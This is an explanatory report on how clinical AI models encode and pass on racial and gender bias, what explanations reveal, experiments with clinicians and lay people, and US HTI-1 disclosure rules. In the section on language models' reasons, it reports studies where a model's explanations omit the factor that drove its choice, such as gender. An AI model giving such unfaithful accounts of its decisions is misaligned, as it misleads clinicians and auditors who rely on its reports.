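Models that read images may have no list of inputs to add up. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

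The researchers then looked for what the models were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and the mix of diseases gave 0.61. Heat maps did not highlight any region consistently, and in most cases one-ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The models still worked on images so heavily filtered that radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. If a diagnostic model used this information, a heat map would be a poor way to detect it, because the signal has no particular location.

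The study did not establish that diagnostic models use race, or find any new disparity. Later researchers have tried to distinguish what a model could reveal about race from what it uses. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* could not reproduce the accurate predictions of race, and it attributes the success the models did have to known differences between the groups.

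Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays. Models whose internal features better predicted patients' demographic group tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, the correlation for race was 0.71. The researchers caution that a model may contain demographic information without using it. Methods that remove demographic shortcuts (patterns that help in the training data but have no clinical basis) narrowed the gaps on the original data. But in five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models that were fairer on that data tended to be less fair on data from elsewhere.

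Newer work suggests that race plays a small direct part in chest X-ray models' diagnoses. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed whatever a weighted sum could link to race from the internal features of six general-purpose image models, then retrained the final diagnostic step. Race was easy to predict from the original features (0.83), but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.77), but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, twelve times as much. The diagnostic gap between racial groups averaged 0.069, far too large for race's direct contribution to explain. The gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. A more flexible program could still predict race after the removal, so the test may have missed some use of it, although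 a more flexible removal method also ranked race and sex far below heart failure.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports no significant racial difference in AUROC for any of 299 chest X-ray models at either of two hospitals. But when the researchers applied one threshold to all patients, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 259 of the models at one hospital and 140 at the other. The gap appeared even in models built on an untrained image encoder. No explanation of a patient's score could reveal this gap, because the threshold is applied after the model produces the score, but a table of false-positive rates by group would show it.

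Software can sometimes detect bias in heat maps when people can't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same team compared the maps of an Alzheimer's classifier with those of models that predict sex or race. The overlap indicated that the classifier used demographic shortcuts, although a human viewer couldn't interpret the cues. Other detectors are less dependable. *ShortKit-ML* combines 13 of them because no single one is reliable in every case, and three reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

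Even a model's confirmed use of demographic information needs interpretation, because a trait such as age changes both the eye and the risk of eye disease. According to *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), earlier audits established that images carry such information but did not settle whether a model's use of it reflects a shortcut or shared biology.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

Many explanation programs fit a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, to the outputs of the original model and show the simpler one to the user. Fidelity is how often the two models give the same answer. A vendor may report an average fidelity of 95%, but if 9,000 patients are in group A and 1,000 in group B, that average is consistent with a fidelity of 97% in group A and only 77% in group B.

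In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured gaps between groups in fidelity, meaning how well a simplified version of a model matches the original. They used data on income, bar-exam results, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. The widely used method LIME, which fits a weighted sum around one person at a time, did worst on the bar-exam data, where its fidelity to a neural network was 21 percentage points lower for one racial group than on average. The gaps were much smaller in the intensive care data, where the simplified versions agreed with the original about equally often for men and women. Those gaps were at most 2.2 points in the main tests, although one decision tree had a gap of eight points by AUROC. This was the only medical dataset and it was split only by sex, so it can't show how large the gaps are in hospital tools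 generally.

These gaps distort an auditor's view of the model's fairness. Suppose a tool flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B, while its simplified version flags 20% and 18%. The simplified version shows a gap of two points, but the real gap is ten. Balagopalan and her colleagues proved that the distortion, here eight points, always equals the difference between the groups' average errors in the simplified version. If the average errors are the same in both groups, the simplified version shows the correct gap, however inaccurate it is otherwise.

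SHAP matched the model equally well across subgroups when it used all the model's inputs. Fidelity gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer inputs, as designers often do to keep it readable. Training the simplified versions on balanced data, or giving extra weight to the cases they got wrong, narrowed some gaps but not others. A hospital can ask for fidelity by subgroup, but it can measure bias without the simplified version by counting the original tool's flags. Counting is also safer because, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a model's explanations can be made to look fair when its decisions are not.

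### Flaws that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation can alert an auditor to a fault that nobody had thought of. They deliberately built faults into models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds, by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one category. The models learned to rely on the mark, so adding it to an image from another category usually changed the answer.

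Heat maps picked out the tag or stripes when the researchers knew about the mark and chose images that contained it. So did a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even when the researchers knew about it. When nobody knew what the fault was, none of the methods detected it reliably, and a blinded study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, which could lead an auditor to investigate a fault that didn't exist.

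*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, using a different scoring method to argue that some explanations may detect unknown faults. Both studies used artificial faults and old image models, so neither settles what today's methods can do. Still, an administrator who already suspects a particular cause is better placed than one who hopes an explanation will suggest it. For an administrator with no suspicion, an automated search for badly served groups is a better place to start.

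### What an attribution implies about a change

An input can have a contribution of zero and still affect a patient's score. An invented model, for example, scores patients only by how deprived their neighbourhood is, and gives the five equal groups, from least to most deprived, risks of 10%, 12%, 13%, 20% and 45%. The average is 20%, so for a patient in the fourth group, who also scores 20%, the contribution of neighbourhood is zero. A model that ignored neighbourhood and gave everyone 20% would produce the same zero. But in the invented model, moving to a neighbourhood in the most deprived group would more than double the patient's score.

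An input's attribution may not show how the patient's score would respond if that input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any method whose contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average, and which treats inputs separately when the model does. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is often used for neural networks. For models about as flexible as a neural network, one can always construct two models in which a patient's input gets the same attribution, but changing that input moves the score in opposite directions. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of predicting the direction better than by guessing.

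The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on real models. The researchers therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Some simpler methods did better on tabular data, but none did on images. The limits do not apply to models that are plain weighted sums, where most attribution methods recover the weights.

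A hospital can't use the group breakdowns to predict what would happen if a patient's circumstances changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this more directly by repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model.

### The reasons that language models give

A language model can generate fluent explanations of its advice, as AI Consult does beside each colour. These explanations are also model output and may not describe what produced the advice.

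*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the newest evidence, a 2026 experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. The researchers removed individual steps from models' written reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions and checked whether the answer changed. Removing a single step changed the answer only about one time in ten, and it improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The study was small. It may also understate the role of the reasoning, because if two steps contain the same information, removing either one would change nothing.

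A hospital that checks only how often a system's advice is right learns little about whether the stated reasons are the real ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested clinical models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for incorrect ones.

Explanations can hide bias by leaving out a factor that influenced the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, chose between a man and a woman. It was more than twice as likely to choose the woman, but its explanations cited age, traits and skills and never mentioned gender. Newer models may behave differently. A purchaser can check with a counterfactual test, which does not rely on the model's stated reasons.

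Testers who count only changed recommendations will miss bias in the text that accompanies them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may give two patients the same recommendation but add assumptions about one of them, for example that they are unlikely to take their medicine or that they feel less pain. A clinician may copy that wording into the notes, where it can influence later care. Testers should therefore compare the text as well.

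### The case for explanation

The evidence above does not support a claim as strong as the one in *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a paper on health-care management, that XAI ensures decisions are fair and unbiased as well as accurate.

The best-known criticism is by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. The clinician often can't tell whether an explanation is right, and falls back on intuition.

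Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that explanations are ambiguous mainly when they concern images. A highlighted patch over a kidney does not show that the model responded to the kidney, whereas a blood glucose result in a patient's record has a clear meaning. A clinician who sees that an odd input drove the score can report it, and several such reports may reveal a general fault. They also argue that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before spending money on a trial. They concede that people misuse explanations, but compare this to the misuse of p-values, which is usually addressed with better training.

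They accept that explanation can't replace testing and does not in general establish causes. Ghassemi wants explanations used to audit systems for flaws and bias, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks. Both sides therefore think explanations can help find faults, but they disagree about whether clinicians looking at one patient at a time can contribute much to that.

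Whether an explanation reveals a bias probably depends on the type of bias. If one hospital records emergency visits differently from another, a clinician might notice that this input's contribution is implausibly large. A clinician probably wouldn't notice a proxy whose contribution is spread over four inputs, or a threshold that produces more false alarms in one group.

Cinà and colleagues also advise using a simple model whenever possible, because people can inspect it directly and don't need a simplified version. That would remove the fidelity problem, but it would not have corrected the care-management score, because the weights in a simple model that predicts cost would have looked just as reasonable.

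## Do people notice bias when they are shown an explanation?

Cinà and colleagues expect that clinicians who see an odd input driving a score will report it. Ghassemi and colleagues think a clinician looking at one patient often can't tell whether an explanation is right. Several research teams have tested whether explanations help people notice bias by giving them advice from a model with a known bias, with or without an explanation, and measuring what they decided.

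### Clinicians and heat maps

Regulators had recommended explanations to limit harm from faulty models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested that advice on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

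Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heat map explaining its predictions highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour said in The Hospitalist that her team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

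Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. With the models, it changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. Heat maps seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the true effect could be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may help a little, but the results make it very unlikely that they undo all of the harm. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

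To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to see that the model was relying on bone, realise that bone density was a proxy for age, and then discount the prediction. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, too few to reveal a pattern. On a real ward they would see more but have less time for each. The participants were fairly young (the median age was 34) and answered an online survey, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

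The result is consistent with earlier research. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) examines experiments on AI-advised decisions and finds that explanations have often failed to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and that in many studies they made people worse at this. Some studies found better decisions with explanations, but this may be only because participants trusted an accurate model more.

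### Explanations that mention gender

An explanation in words is easier to read than a heat map. For *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 lay people online. The participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. They saw a model's recommendation beside each biography and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

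The researchers built two models, one that used words related to the job, such as "faculty", and one that used words associated with gender, such as "husband". They chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendation. A third of the participants saw the job words highlighted, a third saw the gender words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed the stereotype, labelling female professors as teachers or male teachers as professors.

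Accuracy was 59.5% with no explanation, 56.9% with the job words and 58.0% with the gender words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%.

The explanations did change whom the errors affected. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers and 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. The gap fell to 9.7 points among participants who saw the gender words and grew among those who saw the job words. Highlighting gender improved a common measure of fairness because participants became more willing to call any woman a professor, including women who were teachers. They overrode more of the model's mistakes and more of its correct recommendations, in about the same proportion as before.

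Participants also rated the model's fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 for the job words and 2.54 for the gender words, although the recommendations were identical. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Seeing the model as unfair led participants to override it more often, but it did not help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

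The same thing could happen with a clinical score that lists race among its inputs. Staff might distrust it and override it more often, even when including race corrects for poor records, as in the colorectal cancer model. They might also accept a score that lists only diagnoses and past visits, even if it ranks Black patients too low.

### Explanations that mention a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared direct bias with bias through a proxy. Lay participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, using predictions from a model that the researchers had biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, while the other used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against them. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each piece of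 information contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was on the list, but not when the model used university. In both versions, people who saw a chart agreed more with the model's biased predictions, so their decisions were less fair. Some of them therefore recognised a bias and still agreed with the predictions.

This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, in which people overrode the model more often when they saw gender words. The results may differ because the explanations in Schoeffer and colleagues' study contained only words associated with gender, while the charts in the loan study showed gender alongside several items that sounded reasonable, such as the size of the loan. Explanations of clinical scores are probably more like the loan charts.

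Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model treated men and women unequally, and told some of them how strongly each university was associated with gender. In the proxy version, people recognised the unfairness more often if they received both facts, or if they received only the first but also had a chart. Both groups also predicted repayment for more of the women, which made their decisions fairer. The chart alone had not had these effects, but people can only be told about a measured bias if someone has measured it first.

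### How the advice is worded

The advice can be worded as an instruction or as information. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested both wordings on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent, and varied his race and religion at random.

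Some participants received no AI advice. Others received advice from a language model that either was unbiased or more often suggested calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the man's identity made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police when the man was African-American or Muslim.

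| Advice | African-American man, clinicians | African-American man, non-experts | Muslim man, clinicians | Muslim man, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The clinicians' odds ratios were close to those of the non-experts, so clinical training gave little protection.

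The evidence that flags are safer is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had about 80 to 100 clinicians, and for race the margins of error around 1.54 and 1.12 overlap widely. The results are clearer on how far clinicians followed the advice. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that they would call by 2.82, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

Flags also make good advice less influential. When the model was unbiased, an instruction raised the odds of a police call by a factor of 2.74 among clinicians, compared with 1.57 for a flag. A hospital that configures its own alerts would have to decide how much useful influence to give up for some protection against a bias it has not found. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because that model recommended the police unreasonably often. If so, they noticed that it overreacted,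 but may not have noticed that it did so more for some groups than for others.

### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested a warning, which is a simpler remedy than an explanation. They cite a recent meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their first experiment, 175 university students classified images of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy by their predominant colour. An AI made a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which accounted for ten of the samples. This bias had no connection to race or sex.

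One group learned beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third learned nothing about accuracy. They misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the affected samples, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was significant, and only in the second half of the task. The experiment therefore shows that a warning helped, but not that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

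Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group came closest to the true figure of 17%, with an average estimate of 22%, but they still copied the most. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it and used a biased AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

### The decision that reaches the patient

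In all these experiments, the outcome depended on what people did with the model's output. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, distinguish an algorithmic decision, such as a risk score, from a final decision, such as the diagnosis a clinician makes after seeing the score. They argue that a patient has a complaint of unfairness only if the final decision is unfair, because that decision is what affects the patient.

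Grote and Keeling give the example of a model that grades knee pain from X-rays. Doctors have long used a scale that researchers developed in a white British population, and it may miss some physical causes of pain in Black patients. Pierson and colleagues trained the model on a diverse group of American patients, using their own reports of pain, and it accounted for much more of the difference in pain between groups than the scale did. Grote and Keeling suppose that such a model is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. It would then fail a test of equal accuracy, but clinicians who combined it with their own judgement might still reach fairer diagnoses than before.

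A fair score can also lead to unfair decisions. Grote and Keeling describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which online participants saw an algorithm's estimate of a criminal defendant's risk and could depart from it. Participants tended to raise the estimate for Black defendants and lower it for white ones. Green and Chen call this "disparate interaction". In 2022, Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in health care.

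Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 60% of cases in each of two groups, but staff act promptly on 90% of the correct alarms in group A and 60% in group B. The alarm then leads to prompt treatment for 54% of cases in group A and 36% in group B. An audit of the tool would show equal sensitivity but not this difference. To find it, the hospital has to record what staff did after each alarm and compare the groups.

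A small trial with a language model shows why both measurements matter. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman using the same script. They answered four questions about the patient's care, received advice from GPT-4 (a 2023 model), and could then change their answers. Physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% with the white man as the patient and from 63% to 80% with the Black woman.

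The advice helped both groups equally, and the researchers conclude that it did not introduce or worsen bias. It left the original gap of about 16 points in favour of the Black woman almost unchanged. The trial did not reproduce the bias that an earlier study with the same videos found in physicians' answers, perhaps because a researcher was watching. With one case and 25 physicians per group, the trial provides little evidence about patients in general. The advice wasn't biased, so the trial did not test whether physicians would notice biased advice.

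Newer trials with language models have focused on accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier studies mostly neglected how a model's explanations influence physicians, and compares explanation formats. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measures how often physicians submit a wrong diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion on their screen. A hospital could repeat that measurement for each patient group, which would come close to a test of biased advice.

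Grote and Keeling accept that clinicians will find it hard to correct an algorithm's bias when they have little time and can't see how it works. The experiments support that caution, since people mostly passed the bias on, as the doctors in the care-management programme did. A vendor therefore can't excuse a biased score by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. A purchaser can also test the score before buying the tool, but can measure the final decisions only once staff are using it.

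### Which claims for explanation hold up

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) collected 175 articles that link explanation to fairness and grouped their claims into seven types. Many were vague about the kind of fairness or who would benefit. The verdicts below combine the survey's criticisms with the results of the experiments.

| Claim | Support |
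|---|---|
| Explanations make a system fair in general | None. A transparent model can be unfair, and error rates can reveal this without an explanation |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | Weak. A model that gives race little weight can still produce unequal results through other inputs |
| They help people find the source of unfairness | Partial, if analysts have results by group and have decided what counts as unfair |
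| They help people reduce unfairness | Weak. Removing race or sex can make a model worse for the group that the change should help |
| They help people judge whether a system is fair | Partial. Goyal and colleagues found this for direct bias but not for a proxy |
| They make people feel that a system is fair | Mixed, and the feeling is a poor guide to the results |
| They let people act on their own idea of fairness | Partial. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants shifted errors between groups without correcting more of them |

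The survey's database search ended in September 2022, so it largely predates language models in hospitals, but similar claims still appear. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* advises that a disproportionately large contribution from age, race or gender could indicate bias. However, age should contribute heavily to many clinical models, including those for sepsis. The checklist's recommendation to combine explanations with measures of fairness is sounder.

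Deck and colleagues also doubt that explanations help auditors, the group in their survey whose work is closest to an administrator's. Some researchers they cite argue that an audit of outcomes does not need explanations. Others point out that a developer with several equally good models could choose the one whose explanation looks most innocent. In an experiment by John-Mathews, providers had an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose unfairness, because it drew less negative feedback.

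### What this means for administrators and insurers

The participants in these experiments were clinicians, students or members of the public, and they judged one patient, caller, defendant, loan applicant or biography at a time. None of the experiments set out to study administrators, AI committees or insurers. Some of the clinicians may also sit on a committee that approves software, but the researchers did not ask them to choose a tool or set a threshold.

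The percentages don't transfer to administrators, who usually have weeks to decide, can ask for more data, and have no recommended diagnosis to sway them. The pressures that lead a clinician to accept a wrong prediction are probably weaker for a committee.

Administrators probably also judge a model by its list of inputs. Lay people thought a model fairer when its explanation did not mention gender, and a purchaser who relies on a vendor's ranked list makes the same kind of judgement. Professional experience may not help much, since clinical experience did not protect the participants in Adam and colleagues' study. Administrators are also more exposed than clinicians to selective vendors, who may choose which explanations the hospital sees before it signs a contract.

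The most useful finding for a committee is that people made fairer decisions when someone told them about the bias and explained the proxy. A committee could test this on itself by taking a tool with a known fault, such as the cost-based care-management score, and removing its name. Half the members would get a ranked list of the tool's inputs, and the other half would get a table comparing the health of patients of different races who have the same score. If the first half approves the tool and the second half rejects it, the committee would know to ask vendors for the table.

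## What do disclosure documents say about fairness, and does anyone use them?

A committee that wants a table of results by patient group usually has to ask the vendor for it. From January 2025, US rules reduced that need by requiring companies that sold certified health records software to give customers a written account of each predictive tool they supplied with it, including how they had checked the tool for fairness. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The federal office that removed it said it had no public evidence that anyone had opened any of these accounts. Critics replied that the office had looked for evidence of use among the wrong readers.

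### Where the documents came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card should give results for different groups of people, including combinations such as older women, and not only an average.

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for hospitals in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page Model Facts label, shown with a sepsis model as the example, gives directions and warnings like a drug label and names the outcome the model predicts. An administrator who had read "next year's health care cost" as the predicted outcome on a label for the care-management tool would have had a reason to ask more questions.

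The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has its own version, the applied model card. The California Department of Justice reports that the coalition introduced the card in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial.

These forms are all voluntary for vendors, but certification gave the government a way to require disclosure. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, and nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use it. Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH supply most of the country's electronic health records systems, so a certification requirement reaches most hospitals through a few companies.

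### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification programme. In January 2024, it published HTI-1, the first in a series of rules titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

HTI-1 applied to predictive tools, meaning software that has learned relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This definition includes a sepsis score and is broad enough to cover a language model that comments on a doctor's notes. But vendors had to describe only the tools they supplied as part of their certified software, as the law firm Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought a care-management score from another company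 and connected it to its records system had no right to the same information. The records system only had to provide a place for hospital staff to enter that information themselves.

Vendors had to provide 31 items of information, called source attributes, for each covered tool. These ranged from who built and funded the tool to how the vendor would monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the removal of the requirement. Vendors also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks, including the risk of unfairness.

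Eleven of the 31 attributes concern differences between groups of patients. The table below paraphrases them closely, and its last column shows which ones vendors could mark as unavailable.

| Topic | What the vendor had to describe | Could it be marked unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the model uses any of nine patient characteristics, such as race, ethnicity, language, sex or date of birth | No |
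| Training data | How well the data represent patients with those characteristics | No |
| Fairness process | The approach taken to make the tool's output fair | No |
| Fairness process | Approaches to managing, reducing or eliminating bias | No |
| External validation | The data source or setting, other than that of the training and test data, where someone assessed validity and fairness | Yes |
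| External validation | How well the external data represent patients with the nine characteristics | Yes |
| Performance | Fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| Performance | Fairness in data from a different source | Yes |
| Maintenance | How, and how often, someone monitors fairness over time | No |
| Maintenance | Fairness in local data | Yes |
| Updates | How often the vendor corrects performance when it identifies risks to validity or fairness | Yes |

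Only three of the eleven items call for a measured fairness result, and a vendor could mark two of those as unavailable. HTI-1 therefore required vendors to report only one fairness measurement, made on data from the same source as the training data, where a model is likely to perform best.

HTI-1 also let vendors choose which measure to report. The vendor of the invented tool in the earlier example could truthfully have reported only its equal flag rates and left out the gap in sensitivity.

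None of the 31 attributes directly covers what the developers trained the model to predict. The closest is a description of the tool's output, which the maker of a care-management tool could have given as "a risk score" without mentioning cost. The one-page label from 2020 required more on this point than the federal list.

### One tool, described twice

Suppose the invented tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can visit them. Two vendors with identical copies might fill in the same attributes very differently.

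| Attribute | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A readmission risk score | The probability of an unplanned return to the same hospital within 30 days. Returns to other hospitals do not count. The tool flags patients at 20% or above |
| Patient characteristics used as inputs | Demographic data where clinically appropriate | Date of birth and sex. Not race, ethnicity or language |
| Representativeness of training data | A large and diverse national dataset | 150,000 stays at four urban teaching hospitals, 2019 to 2022. Group B made up 8% of patients |
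| Approach to fairness | Our responsible AI team reviews every model | We compared sensitivity and calibration by group. The model understates group B's risk by 30%, and we have not yet corrected this |
| Fairness in test data from the same source | Flag rates are equal across groups | At the 20% threshold, sensitivity is 70% in group A (800 cases) and 45% in group B (400 cases) |
| Fairness in data from a different source | Not available | Not available. We have tested the tool only at the four training hospitals |
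| Monitoring of fairness | Ongoing | Every six months at hospitals that send us outcomes, most recently in March 2026 |

Everything Vendor 1 wrote could be true, but an administrator could not act on any of it. Vendor 2's entries make its product look worse but are more useful to a purchaser. The sensitivity figures are a reason to ask for a corrected model before signing, and the 8% figure is a reason to test the tool locally if group B makes up a larger share of the hospital's patients.

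The description of the output may be the most useful entry, because it reveals a weakness in the vendor's own fairness figures. If 10% of group A's readmissions and 30% of group B's are to other hospitals, group A had about 889 readmissions instead of the recorded 800, and group B had about 571 instead of 400. The tool's predicted risks add up to 800 in group A and 280 in group B, so it understates group A's risk by 10% and group B's by about half. Vendor 2 honestly reported a 30% understatement for group B, but its records missed more of that group's readmissions. A hospital that reads the entry can ask an insurer for claims data, which cover every hospital a patient visits.

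HTI-1 required complete and up-to-date descriptions in plain language, but it set no minimum for what a fairness result had to include, so a candid vendor is at a disadvantage unless purchasers refuse entries like Vendor 1's.

### What vendors and regulators publish

Published documents have often had gaps. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared Epic's documentation of its own models with published reporting guidelines. Much of the recommended information was missing. The study predates HTI-1, so it describes what one large vendor wrote when certification did not require more. It may indicate what vendors will write once the requirement is gone, although hospitals now know more about what to ask for.

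The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some AI tools as medical devices and publishes a summary of each decision. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that very few of these summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the developer's studies. Most also left out the patients' ages. The FDA may have seen this information in the developer's confidential application, but a purchaser who has only the summary cannot tell.

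Hospitals in California described similar gaps when the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking about their software in August 2022. Many relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated important information as proprietary.

A complete document can also be wrong. Bonta's office cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health care AI company that it says made false claims about its products to providers. HTI-1 gave hospitals a written statement to compare with a tool's later performance, but a hospital would still have needed to test the tool itself to discover that the statement was false.

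### How the requirement ended

HTI-1 lost its political support soon after the first entries became available. When the office adopted the rule, it cited two executive orders, one on racial equity that addressed bias in AI and one on the risks of AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered a review of actions that agencies had taken under the order on AI risks.

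In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, in which it proposed to remove the source attributes. It acknowledged that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before the order on AI risks, but said that many of their aims matched the order's. The California Department of Justice objected, citing court decisions, that an executive order does not release an agency from its legal duty to justify changing a rule.

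ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. The rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises another seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The decision-support criterion is one of the seven. Vendors no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or follow the risk-management requirements, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

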